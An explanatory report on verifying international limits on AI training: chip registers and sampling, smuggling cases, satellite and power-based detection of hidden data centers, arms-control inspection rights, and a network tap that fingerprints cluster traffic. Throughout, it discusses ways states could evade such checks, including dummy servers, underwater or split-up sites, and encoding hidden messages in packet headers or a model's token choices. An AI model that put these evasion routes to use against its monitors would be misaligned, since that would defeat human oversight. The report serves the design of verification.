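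After testing a chip, the manufacturer would enter it in the register under a unique serial number. The seller and buyer would separately report each sale, the shipper would report dispatch and arrival, and the data center would report which server the chip went into. Owners would report any later move, repair or resale. When a chip reached the end of its life, inspectors would watch it being destroyed. For each chip, the register would hold the serial number, model and rated speed, the factory and date of manufacture, every owner, the current location, and whether the chip is working, under repair, retired or destroyed.

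Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists ways chips could escape a chip count. A factory could under-report its output or run undeclared machines, or a state could build a secret factory. Chips could also be diverted from a data center, a warehouse, a truck, or the facility that is supposed to destroy them. One way to prevent diversion from the destruction facility is to store retired chips until they are obsolete, when there is little reason to steal them.

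Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors check the location and owner of randomly chosen chips throughout this chain, possibly exempting people who own only a few. The exemption would need care, because one owner could hold 10,000 chips through a hundred front companies with a hundred chips each.

A rival could also learn from the register who has the most computing capacity and which buildings to bomb. Baker and colleagues consider this information less sensitive than a developer's models and code, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. A state could reveal less by first handing over a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint that hides the register's contents but would expose any later change to them. It would then show inspectors only the entries they picked.

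### The opening balance

Millions of chips are already in use, and no one has kept a register of where they went after leaving the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates from Epoch AI, a research organization, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch's separate catalog of large data centers covers buildings that house only 15 percent of the 20.2 million chips, so for most chips, public evidence shows at most who owns them.

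Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the remaining chips and leave something like a million unaccounted for. They use this rough guess as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, though it is too high to be very reassuring.

Smuggled chips make the opening balance less reliable. In September 2026, federal prosecutors charged the owner of a California company with smuggling more than $300 million of restricted hardware to China through Malaysia and Singapore, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). One purchase order in the indictment was for 27 H100 servers, at about $7.6 million. If each server held eight chips, $300 million would buy about 8,500 H100s at that price. The actual number is uncertain because the shipments also included older A100s.

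A government might hesitate to declare smuggled chips, because doing so would confirm the smuggling and could help prosecutors find the suppliers. The parties could offer an amnesty and register existing chips without asking how the owners got them. Washington would probably dislike an amnesty, but without one, China would have a reason to leave out the chips that American records are most likely to miss.

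Chips made in China are a different problem because Chinese companies hold the production records and American customs data won't show the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think a covert factory could not make frontier AI chips today, so under-reporting by known factories is the more realistic worry. Inspectors could monitor those factories from the day an agreement started, but they would have to reconstruct earlier output from company records and equipment.

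Inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when a state joined, if monitoring captured every new chip after that. That is a good reason to start recording chip production and sales before any agreement exists.

### How many chips to check

Inspectors could not visit millions of chips, so they would check a random sample. Suppose that a fraction d of the chips in the register are missing from their declared locations. A randomly chosen chip is then present with probability 1 − d. If inspectors choose n chips independently, all of them are present with probability (1 − d)ⁿ, so:

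probability of finding at least one gap = 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the chips are missing, the probability that 300 random checks reveal at least one missing chip is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. As a rule of thumb, 95 percent confidence takes about 3/d checks, where d is the fraction of chips missing.

The number of checks needed to detect a given percentage of missing chips does not depend on the total number of chips, provided that the total is much larger than the sample. Three hundred checks can detect a 1 percent shortfall as reliably among ten million chips as among 100,000. But 1 percent of ten million is 100,000 chips, which is far too many to leave unaccounted for. To detect 10,000 missing from ten million, inspectors would need about 3,000 checks.

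Inspectors would also have to choose chips individually, not by server. Checking every chip in 38 eight-chip servers gives a sample of 304, but a cheat would probably remove whole servers. If 1 percent of the servers were gone, inspectors who checked only 38 would have just a 32 percent chance of noticing. Inspectors have to draw the sample after the state has fixed its register and visit soon afterward, or the state could move chips between sites ahead of them.

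An honest state's records will have errors too. If one entry in 500 is wrong because of repairs and typing errors, inspectors who check 300 entries will find at least one error 45 percent of the time. A single missing chip is a reason to ask questions, but inspectors would need to know the normal error rate before drawing any stronger conclusion.

### Dummy servers

The formula works only if inspectors can tell when a chip is missing. American export-control checks suggest that this is difficult. The Commerce Department sometimes sends officials to a foreign buyer after delivery to confirm that the goods are still there, a procedure called post-shipment verification.

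In August 2025, the compliance team of the server maker Super Micro Computer recorded a count of 2,107 servers. At eight chips each, that many servers would hold nearly 17,000 chips. Prosecutors allege that the inspectors saw nonworking dummies and that the real equipment had already gone to China, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports that the defendants allegedly set up the dummies, which were physical replicas, in the buyer's warehouses.

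The Commerce Department did its own check in December. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors say that surveillance cameras filmed a broker and an accomplice using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the dummies, and that the dummies then passed the government's audit as well. The broker pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026. A co-founder of Super Micro has pleaded not guilty, and the company is not a defendant.

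If every dummy chip passes inspection, no sample is large enough to reveal that real chips are missing. If half of the dummies pass, 300 checks have a 78 percent chance of detecting a 1 percent loss, instead of 95 percent. Inspectors should therefore switch the server on, read an identifier from the chip itself, and time a set calculation that only a real chip could finish fast enough. These tests take longer than reading a sticker and require the owner to interrupt other work. Chips that report their own location could reduce the number of visits, if inspectors could trust the reports.

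### Searching for undeclared sites

Even a perfect check of the register would miss chips that were never in it. Wasil and colleagues listed ten methods for detecting unauthorized data centers and training runs. Five need little or no access to the suspected country: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three more, inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers, need the host's permission. The last two, location tracking and reporting by the chips, depend on rules for manufacturers.

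For each method, they gave a precedent and a way to evade it. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the verification literature had not worked out how small a site these methods could still find, and they try to estimate that size. The table draws on both papers.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Does it need the other state's consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs | Construction, power equipment, large cooling plants | Small, buried or disguised sites | No |
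| Infrared images | Steady heat from machines that run day and night | Heat released underground or into deep or moving water | No |
| Aircraft and drones | Finer detail of a building's exterior | Anything with an ordinary exterior | Yes, unless the flight is covert |
| Electricity records | Large loads that barely change during the day | Sites with their own generators, or that resemble factories | Yes, unless spies obtain the records |
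| Customs records | Unusual imports of chips | Domestic chips and false destinations | Not for the exporter's own records |
| Financial records | Large purchases by unlikely buyers | Shell companies | Only for records held in that state |
| Supplier documents and permits | Orders and building plans | Secret contracts and small projects | Not if they are public or held abroad |
| Ground sensors | Vibration, noise and underground digging | Sites with good damping; any site far from a sensor | Usually, because they must be nearby |
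| Whistleblowers | What a site is for and who controls it | Projects with a small, loyal staff | Not for a tip; yes for regular interviews |

### What satellite images can show

Cooling equipment usually distinguishes a data center from other large buildings. Ten thousand H100s and the servers around them draw about 10 megawatts, all of which turns into heat. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a site of that scale needs large water-cooled chillers or an array of cooling towers, although the computers fit into a building of about 2,000 square meters. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower.

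A data center with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or hotel. One with 100 fits in a 12-meter container that looks ordinary from the outside.

The results of the one test that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on fit these physical differences. In that test, a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies buildings as data centers identified every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a site with about 10,000 H100-equivalents is mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide it.

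They warn that the figure rests on this single analysis. It shows that sites of that size can be detected but sets no lower bound, and intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller ones. Four missed buildings are too few to establish the smallest detectable size. The figure could also be too optimistic, since a cheat would try to hide the cooling. With active concealment, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

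Finding a data center does not reveal what is inside. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Thiergart, notes that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others. Epoch combines images with permits, company filings and a model of cooling equipment to estimate a site's chips. 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters* reports that Epoch still expects to miss some obscure sites, including many below 100 megawatts that together could hold a lot of compute. Epoch expects these gaps even in the United States, where local newspapers and planning boards discuss new data centers in public.

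### Hiding the heat

Wasil and colleagues considered infrared imaging particularly promising because the heat from chips is hard to mask, but they noted that operators could avoid detection by pumping the heat into a large body of water. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) considered the extreme case of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. They calculated that a current of only about 0.17 meters per second would carry off 200 megawatts of heat while warming the water by no more than 0.3 °C, which is hard to distinguish from natural variation. Microphones could pick up the hum of the transformers, but probably only within 5 to 20 kilometers, and ships and wind farms hum at the same frequency.

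The construction would be much easier to notice. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cable that such a site would need. Maintenance would also be difficult. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours, and many common repairs require someone to handle the hardware. Teague and colleagues therefore think that a cheat would more likely choose a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building. Trucks can deliver servers there without attracting attention, and technicians can walk in.

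### Electricity, paperwork and people

A site that looks ordinary may use an unusual amount of power, but a steady load of 10 megawatts could also come from a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some as large as 500 megawatts. A load of 1 megawatt could also come from a hospital or a cold-storage warehouse. A state could also give its secret site a private generator, or build it inside a power plant so that the electricity never reaches the public grid.

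Trade paperwork may be false. In the California case, the packing list showed the 27 servers going to Kuala Lumpur, a shipment that needed no license at the time. Prosecutors allege that the servers soon went on to China. The Commerce Department announced in November that it would require licenses for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, except for buyers headquartered in the United States.

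Bank records and emails helped prosecutors reconstruct the route. In 2024, the company received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies, but the charges came in September 2026. Investigators may have known much earlier, but a 90-day training run could finish long before a case like this reached court. Financial records seem more useful for showing how many chips have gone missing than for stopping a training run in progress.

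Employees may be the best source on a well-hidden site, because building a large model takes many people. Baker and colleagues count 287 names among the listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 529 for Llama 3, not including many of the people who built and maintained the data centers. They suggest letting employees confidentially read parts of their employer's declaration, so that someone who works at an undeclared site would notice it was missing. Inspectors would also meet staff regularly in person, which makes it harder to silence anyone.

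American securities law pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. A reward like that would do little to persuade an engineer whose own government had ordered the violation, unless the engineer's family could leave the country too. A covert project could also hire fewer people as AI systems take over more of the engineering, which would leave fewer potential whistleblowers.

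### What 10,000 hidden chips could do

Suppose a state hid 10,000 H100s, at the edge of what Koopmanschap and Barten consider detectable. At 40 percent of peak speed, the chips would perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days.

Wasil and colleagues put the largest training runs of 2024 at about 10²⁵ FLOP, so a single hidden site could have exceeded that amount in one season. Whether this would break an agreement depends on the limit the parties set. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four treaty proposals with limits of 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and, in two cases, 10²⁷ FLOP. At the same speed, H100s would reach those limits as follows.

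| Limit on a training run | Time for 10,000 hidden chips to reach it | Chips needed to reach it in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 days | 320 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 29 days | 3,200 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 8 years | 320,000 |

Satellites could therefore do much of the monitoring for a limit of 10²⁷, because anyone trying to break it quickly would need a site of more than 300 megawatts. They would be less useful for the 10²⁴ limit in the MIRI draft treaty, because four shipping containers could hold 320 chips and satellites are unlikely to spot them. A treaty that strict would have to rely almost entirely on the chip register and on informants.

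A given amount of cooling can also support a growing amount of undeclared compute. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, an entry in its directory of data centers, estimates that the Nebraska site has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts, and projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts in the third quarter of 2028. On those figures, 10 megawatts would support about 8,400 H100-equivalents now and 23,000 then, so a detection limit that stayed at 10 megawatts could miss sites with nearly three times as much compute.

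### Splitting a run among small sites

A cheat could also divide the 10,000 chips among ten sites of 1,000, each with ordinary-looking cooling, but slow communication between the sites would hold up training. In conventional training, the chips combine their adjustments after every step. For a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, one exchange is 200 gigabytes, which takes 160 seconds over a line that carries 10 gigabits per second. If each step takes ten seconds of computation, the chips would spend most of their time waiting.

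Low-bandwidth training methods reduce the waiting by letting each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. With one exchange every 500 steps, the same line would add only about 3 percent to the running time. But the copies diverge between exchanges, so the developer may need more compute to get an equally good model. Reinforcement learning should be easier to split up, because separate sites can generate and score answers and send back mostly text.

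It is unclear how large a run a state could manage this way in secret. Wasil and colleagues listed distributed training as a means of evasion in 2024, and Baker and colleagues wrote a year later that decentralized AI development was increasingly successful. Koopmanschap and Barten expect low-bandwidth methods to make compute limits harder to enforce and to let developers use consumer graphics cards, which most chip registers would not cover. They do not estimate how soon this will happen. It would be unwise to design a treaty on the assumption that a large run has to happen in one building.

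More sites give inspectors more chances to find one. If each site independently has a 5 percent chance of discovery, inspectors have a 40 percent chance of finding at least one of ten sites and a more than 99 percent chance of finding at least one of a hundred. But the chance per site probably falls as the sites get smaller, and finding one container of chips is weak evidence of a 10,000-chip project.

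Splitting the run across small buildings does not reduce the number of chips it needs. A state that could hide ten such buildings would still have to get 10,000 AI chips without leaving a gap in the register, or use many more consumer cards. Recording the next million chips as they leave the factory would probably do more against this kind of evasion than buying better satellite images.

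## What inspectors may do on site

To check a chip register, inspectors have to enter the buildings where the chips are. Arms control treaties have given inspectors four rights: to visit declared sites routinely, to live beside a few important ones, to leave cameras and seals in place between visits, and to inspect a site they suspect (a challenge inspection). A government can accept some of these rights and refuse others, and it can negotiate the limits on each, including who holds the camera.

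### Four rights of access

The table shows how existing treaties handle each right. The INF rules come from the treaty's inspection protocol, published online by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The challenge inspection rules come from the Chemical Weapons Convention, as presented in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

| Right | Notice | Areas open | Equipment | Records | What the host may withhold |
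|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine visit (INF missile bases) | Inspectors name the site after landing; the host gets them there within nine hours | The whole declared site, except spaces too small for a banned item | Measuring tools, scales, radiation detectors | A site diagram and the host's own count | Small spaces; use of any equipment unrelated to the treaty |
| Permanent presence (INF missile factories) | None, since inspectors live there | Gates and perimeter | Scales, vehicle sensors, imaging equipment | Declarations of large shipments | Small vehicles; the inside of most missile containers |
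| Cameras and seals (IAEA and INF) | None, since devices run continuously | Agreed points at declared sites | Cameras, seals, devices that authenticate data | Footage and sensor readings | Under INF rules, the host could not interfere with installed equipment |
| Challenge inspection (chemical weapons) | At least 12 hours before inspectors land | Any site, though the host negotiates how much they see | Approved instruments and sampling kits | Vehicle exit logs, a site map, other records the host makes available | Secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, if it offers other evidence |

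The INF rules on equipment would suit data centers well. The host examined everything the inspectors brought and could impound anything unrelated to the treaty. At missile bases, only the inspectors' escorts could take photographs. They used the inspectors' instant camera, and each side kept a copy. In a data center, the same rule would stop an inspector from photographing a whole network layout while pretending to record a serial number.

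A routine visit does not mean that a site is under suspicion. The British energy department, DESNZ, tells chemical companies that most declared industrial sites can be inspected, and that the visits check each country's annual declarations. Some sites also have a standing agreement that settles in advance what inspectors may see. Very large AI data centers are few enough that governments could negotiate such an agreement for each one.

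Remote monitoring has usually supplemented human inspectors. The START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons allowed television cameras at monitored factories, according to the US State Department's *Characteristics and Methods of Use of Equipment*, but it also gave inspectors a continuous presence there. In a data center, a camera aimed at the loading dock would show servers leaving. One aimed at the racks would also show who repairs them and how engineers change the cabling, so the host would have good reason to dispute where each camera points.

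### The factory gate at Votkinsk

The clearest precedent for a permanent presence is the INF Treaty, under which a team of thirty American inspectors was stationed at Votkinsk and a Soviet team of the same size in Utah. *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* (Lifflander, 2012) recounts that the Soviet team arrived in June 1988 to watch the Hercules plant, which made Pershing II missiles. The Soviet Union made a considerable concession by admitting inspectors to Votkinsk, which had been closed to foreigners.

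The inspectors monitored what left the factory and had no general right to watch the work inside. This was difficult because the protocol allowed a monitored factory to keep shipping permitted missiles, some with a stage that looked from the outside like part of a banned missile. The host had to declare any shipment large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile. Inspectors could weigh and measure every vehicle, but had to let through those too small to hold one. They could measure missile containers and take images of their contents, but could look inside only eight times a year. Large shipments left through one main gate, and the site could have no more than two other exits, both fitted with sensors.

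An AI site could copy this arrangement by moving all hardware through a single gate, where inspectors would log every server that came in or went out. They would then need to enter the server halls much less often. AI chips would be easier to smuggle out than missile stages, since a chip fits in a backpack. Inspectors at the gate would be reasonably good at catching bulk removals, because 1,000 chips fill 125 eight-chip servers. They would not detect model weights sent out over a fiber-optic cable, or a forbidden training run carried out entirely inside the building.

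Staffing also limits how many sites can have permanent inspectors. Posting thirty inspectors at each of 100 data centers would require 3,000, about thirty times the number the OPCW employs. Permanent presence therefore makes sense only at the largest sites, unless governments move most chips into a few buildings.

### Challenge inspections and managed access

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member may request an inspection in another member's territory, to be carried out "anywhere without delay". The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* sets out the rules. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members (31 of 41) vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. An AI agreement should also let inspections go ahead by default, which would avoid the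 veto problem in the MIRI draft.

Access "without delay" can still take days. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. At an undeclared site, it then has up to 36 hours to bring them to the perimeter and can spend another 72 hours negotiating exactly where the perimeter runs, so inspectors might not get inside until five days after the notice. The inspection can last no more than 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it.

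Five days is much too long for a data center. Chemical inspectors can take wipes and soil samples that may still hold traces of what a plant made, but a data center's operator can stop a training run in seconds and delete the logs soon afterward. The host also has no duty to record departing vehicles until 12 hours after the inspectors land, which is a full day after it is notified, even with the minimum notice. Even then, inspectors may not search people leaving on foot or in their own cars, any of whom could carry a model's weights on a portable drive.

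An AI agreement would need to get inspectors to the site within hours and require the operator to preserve its logs from the moment it receives notice. The arrangement would be safer still if the operator handed over a cryptographic commitment to its logs every day, so that inspectors could detect later changes.

Managed access lets the host shield secrets unrelated to the treaty. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or limit inspectors to a certain number of buildings, which they choose at random. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion another way, such as by lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway. It may not use its right to protect national security to conceal a violation.

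These measures work in a chemical plant because the computers there are incidental. In an AI data center, covering the racks and logging off the terminals would hide what is in dispute. The parties would need a new list that let the host hide code, weights and customers' names but always required it to show chip identifiers, total power use and every cable leaving the building.

Practice inspections suggest that hosts can give inspectors more access than they expect. The main lesson from British trials at sensitive government sites was that no building is too sensitive for some form of access, given careful preparation (Tucker 2002, *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). Inspectors also became suspicious when a host seemed too helpful. But the government running these rehearsals wanted them to work, and trials in various countries used teams of only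 about ten people. In the United States, the president can deny a request to inspect any facility under the national security exception in the statute that implements the Convention (available on govinfo).

No member has requested a challenge inspection since the Convention took effect in 1997, as OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms. The OPCW has instead investigated suspected chemical attacks through improvised missions, in Syria and elsewhere. Tucker noted that the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations without requesting an inspection. He expected any government considering a request to worry about exposing its intelligence sources and about retaliation in kind. The United States and its allies launched airstrikes a week after the chemical attack on Douma, Syria, on 7 April 2018. *Requesting a Challenge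 Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead.

Practical preparations are also incomplete. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the Convention's 193 members had not named an entry point for inspectors, and 107 had not told the OPCW which radio frequencies its teams could use. In November 2026, the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual budget, largely because of unpaid American dues, and planned to pause operational activities in December, according to The Straits Times' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026).

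Inspectors under the INF Treaty could visit missile bases at short notice without alleging a violation. An AI agreement could give each side a fixed number of such visits every year and keep formal challenges for emergencies. A government could then look into a suspicion without announcing it or revealing its source.

### Three visits or seven

The number of visits would still be contentious, as it was in the 1963 test-ban talks, when the Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspectors were needed because seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspections also created opportunities for espionage. As Mark Daley explains in War on the Rocks, both figures were political judgments about how much doubt a government would accept, not technical calculations.

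A simple calculation shows what the two sides were arguing over. Suppose that instruments flag 35 unexplained events in a year, and that one is a real violation that looks no different from the rest. Three inspections would have a 9 percent chance of including the violation, and seven would have a 20 percent chance. If better instruments cut the number of unexplained events to ten, three inspections would have a 30 percent chance, more than seven had with the worse instruments, and seven would have a 70 percent chance.

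Negotiators should therefore measure how often their monitoring devices raise false alarms before they negotiate a quota of visits. They could also let the quota vary with the number of unexplained alarms in the previous year. A host that wanted fewer foreign inspectors in its server halls would then have a reason to help fix the devices. It would also have a reason to suppress alarms, so the count would have to come from equipment it couldn't alter.

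### A visit to a data center

A routine visit might cover a site that has declared 10,000 H100 chips in 1,250 servers, drawing about 10 megawatts. Before the visit, the host would supply floor plans, a network diagram and the site's entries in the chip register. The inspectors would start by comparing the building with its declared design, which nuclear inspectors call design information verification. They would measure the halls, look for doors and cable ducts missing from the plans, and compare the transformers and cooling plant with the declared load. Enough equipment for 20 megawatts could indicate a hidden second hall, or just the spare capacity that data centers install in case something fails.

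Next, they would count the servers and test a random sample of chips. A sample of about 300 would give them a good chance of noticing if 1 percent of the chips were missing. If each test took ten minutes, a single team would need 50 hours, which is twice the normal length of an INF visit to a missile base. Five teams could finish in ten hours.

The tests would also disrupt the host's work. A sample of 300 chips would be spread across roughly 270 servers, more than a fifth of the site's total, and interrupting even one server can halt a synchronized training run. It would make sense to test when the run pauses to save its progress, provided inspectors watch the racks until then so nobody can swap the hardware.

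The inspectors would then trace cables from some of the sampled servers to the switches, count the lines leaving the building, and read the main power meter. The operator would need to explain a reading of 15 megawatts, but a reading of 10 would not rule out an undeclared hall, because the operator could have switched it off that morning.

Inspectors would next check the seals and monitoring devices. They would compare each seal with a photograph from the previous visit, and look for gaps in the camera footage and new cables that bypass a device. Finally, they would collect power readings, repair orders, delivery records, and the software's log of which job ran on which chips. Under INF rules, a member of each side signed every measurement, and inspectors stored their equipment at the entry point in a secure building that neither side could open alone. The parties could store copies of sensitive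 logs at the data center in the same way, so that inspectors could consult them again without taking them abroad.

By the end of the visit, the inspectors would know a good deal about the building and its hardware, but not which jobs the chips had run. The operator could show them a list, but it would include only what the operator's software reports.

One lesson of the British trials was to follow audit trails, and inspectors could check a data center's many records for inconsistencies. If the log shows light use in a month when power readings were high and technicians replaced an unusual number of chips, inspectors should ask why. They could also question the technicians separately. But a careful cheat would falsify all the records together, and a forbidden training run could produce the same power bill as a permitted one. To establish which workload ran, inspectors would need at least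 one of the hardware layers that Baker and colleagues propose.

### Military clusters, clouds and mixed sites

Military and intelligence clusters are the hardest to inspect, because even the number of chips may be secret. For small clusters, the parties could adapt a rule from the INF Treaty, which gave inspectors no right to enter a room too small to hold a banned missile. An AI agreement could exempt rooms with a small power supply, since a room whose cables can deliver only 100 kilowatts can't run many more than 100 H100s. Inspectors could check the cables from outside the room. The parties would have to lower the power cutoff as chips became more efficient.

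For larger classified clusters, the parties could let each state keep a fixed number of chips that inspectors may count but whose work they may not examine, and assume that all of them are being used to break the rules. At 40 percent of peak speed, about 79,000 H100s would take a year to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so if that were the training limit, each military could have a large private cluster without being able to exceed the limit quickly. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, only 79 chips would be enough to reach it in a year, and no military would accept so small an allowance. A strict cap on training may therefore require inspectors to examine military work, because a military could use any sizable exemption to exceed the cap.

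A single commercial cloud building may hold the property of thousands of customers, many of them foreign, who never agreed to an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the host take account of its constitutional duties on property rights and searches, and American companies would surely invoke them. Inspectors could ask only which accounts used more than, say, 1,000 chips for more than two weeks, which would leave out most customers. A customer who expected the question could spread a run across many accounts, so the provider would also have to check who controlled them.

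If a cloud data center is in a third country, that country's government must also consent to inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union kept missiles in several allied countries, and *Implementing the INF-Treaty* notes that on-site inspections there needed those countries' consent. The treaty's protocol listed entry points in seven of them. The parties to an AI agreement should get consent from host countries, such as Malaysia, before they need to inspect a site there.

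Mixed sites combine these problems. Daley points out that a single cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programs. In a chemical plant, the host can cover a secret machine and let inspectors see the rest. But the same chips in a cluster might handle customer requests and classified work at different times, so there may be no particular machine to cover.

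### Building monitored sites apart

One solution is to put monitored AI chips in separate buildings, away from other computing and from sensitive military sites. Scher and Thiergart suggest something similar in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which is to move AI chips into a small number of data centers. Companies would still own the chips and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now.

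The chemical weapons rules show why it would help to keep AI data centers separate from other buildings. The perimeter that a state requests must run at least 10 meters outside any building, so it can't enclose just one floor or hall. Inspectors may also work in a band up to 50 meters wide beyond the perimeter. Under similar rules, inspecting an AI hall in a shared building would bring in the whole building, while buildings more than 60 meters from a separate data center would stay outside the inspection.

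Separating AI clusters from other sensitive work would make refusing an inspection harder to justify, because the host couldn't claim that inspectors might see, for example, a radar laboratory in the same building. It would also make permanent monitoring affordable. But moving existing clusters would be expensive and slow, and a few huge sites would be tempting targets in a war. Armed forces would also still want their own AI chips, and a state that wanted to cheat would naturally use those. Separation is most attractive for sites not yet built, where a single gate for hardware and a separate power meter would add little to the cost.

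### Access in place of technology

Scher and Thiergart argue more broadly that greater physical access can often substitute for immature verification technology. When they wrote, chips that securely report their location were at least two years away, but inspectors could start visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras immediately if the political obstacle were overcome.

This is convincing for counting chips but less so for identifying workloads. The obvious substitute for a missing device is to let inspectors read the code, which the host most wants to protect. Re-running a sample of the work would require a computing facility that both sides trusted, which Scher and Thiergart themselves call "a tall order".

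Their most promising example lies between the two. Inspectors could divide a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and only a slow connection to the outside. That connection could carry text answers to users but would be too slow for many groups to train a large model together. At 100 megabits per second, one 200-gigabyte exchange of training adjustments would take about four and a half hours. Inspectors would have to trace the cables and keep watching them, but wouldn't need to see any code.

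A single group could still train a model on its own. At 40 percent of peak speed, 128 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months, though 10²⁵ would take more than six years. Training methods that exchange data less often would weaken the restriction. The restriction would also slow the host's everyday use, because loading a new model with a terabyte of weights over that line would take 22 hours.

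Even without seeing any code, a rival's engineers could learn how the host connects and cools its chips, and how often they fail, by walking through the halls during an inspection. Daley adds that monitoring could reveal how quickly a state can mobilize its computing power and which sites support national security work.

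## Network taps and power meters

Network taps and power meters could monitor a data center between inspectors' visits without any change to the chips. A tap on the cables gives evidence of what data entered and left the building. A power meter gives some evidence of how much computing took place and what kind it was.

### The Secure Gateway Device

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tap called the Secure Gateway Device. It would make a cryptographic fingerprint of all traffic entering or leaving an AI cluster, so that a host could not secretly send out the results of undeclared work. The host could still train a forbidden model inside the building, but the model would be much less useful if its weights could not leave and inspectors could check any answer sent out.

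Every cable between the cluster and the outside would run through the device. Users' requests normally arrive encrypted, and a gateway at the edge of the site decrypts them. The device would sit between that gateway and the internal network that carries requests to the servers, so it would handle unencrypted requests. If the company also encrypts its internal traffic, the device would fingerprint the encrypted version, and the host would store the keys for later checks. A large site would probably need many devices, perhaps one for every few thousand chips.

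Data crosses a network in packets, each with a header that contains the information needed to deliver it. Some header fields can hold almost any number, so a host could hide a message in them, or do so by varying the gaps between packets. To prevent this, the device would overwrite those fields with random numbers and release the packets on a fixed schedule.

Whoever chose the random numbers could also hide a message in them. To prevent this, each side would supply its own number generator. Each generator would commit to a number before either revealed its own, and the device would combine the two numbers so that neither side could control the result.

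A processor that the inspecting side trusts would then compute a hash (a short fingerprint) of the contents of each group of packets. Only the hashes would go to the inspectors, over a dedicated optical fiber. Both sides would receive each hash at almost the same time, so both could timestamp it. The host would keep the full data for as long as the agreement required.

Inspectors could later pick any hash and challenge the host to account for it. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token, the word fragment that a language model produces at each step. If the first two answers have 120 and 70 tokens, the first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. The host would look up which answers the hash covers and send them, with the requests that produced them, to a separate, secure facility. The facility would re-run the work, rebuild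 the 150 packets and compare the hashes. The inspectors would learn whether the hashes matched without seeing the text.

As with the chip register, a random sample would be enough. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96 percent chance of including at least one false record.

### Keeping secrets in and messages out

Under this arrangement, a rival's processor would handle the host's customers' conversations in plain text, so the host must be able to confirm that the processor sends out only hashes. Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a passive optical splitter on the fiber to the inspectors. The splitter diverts some of the light, giving the host a copy of everything sent. The host would also control the timing of the hashes, so the processor could not signal through delays. A second splitter would let the inspecting side confirm that the host had not altered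 the hashes on the way. Neither side would have to trust a processor supplied by the other, though someone would still have to guard the equipment.

Inspectors might also try to guess the text behind a hash. If each hash covered a single token, they could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in a model's vocabulary and find the match. Even if each hash covered seven tokens, one specialized chip as fast as a bitcoin miner could try every plausible phrase in about a month. Grouping 100 packets under each hash would make guessing hopeless.

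The inspecting side, conversely, needs to know that the host can't smuggle out significant amounts of data, and the design has a serious weakness here. Language models choose among likely tokens partly at random, so a host could steer the choices to encode a message. Re-running the answers would expose large deviations, but the check has to tolerate small ones because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware.

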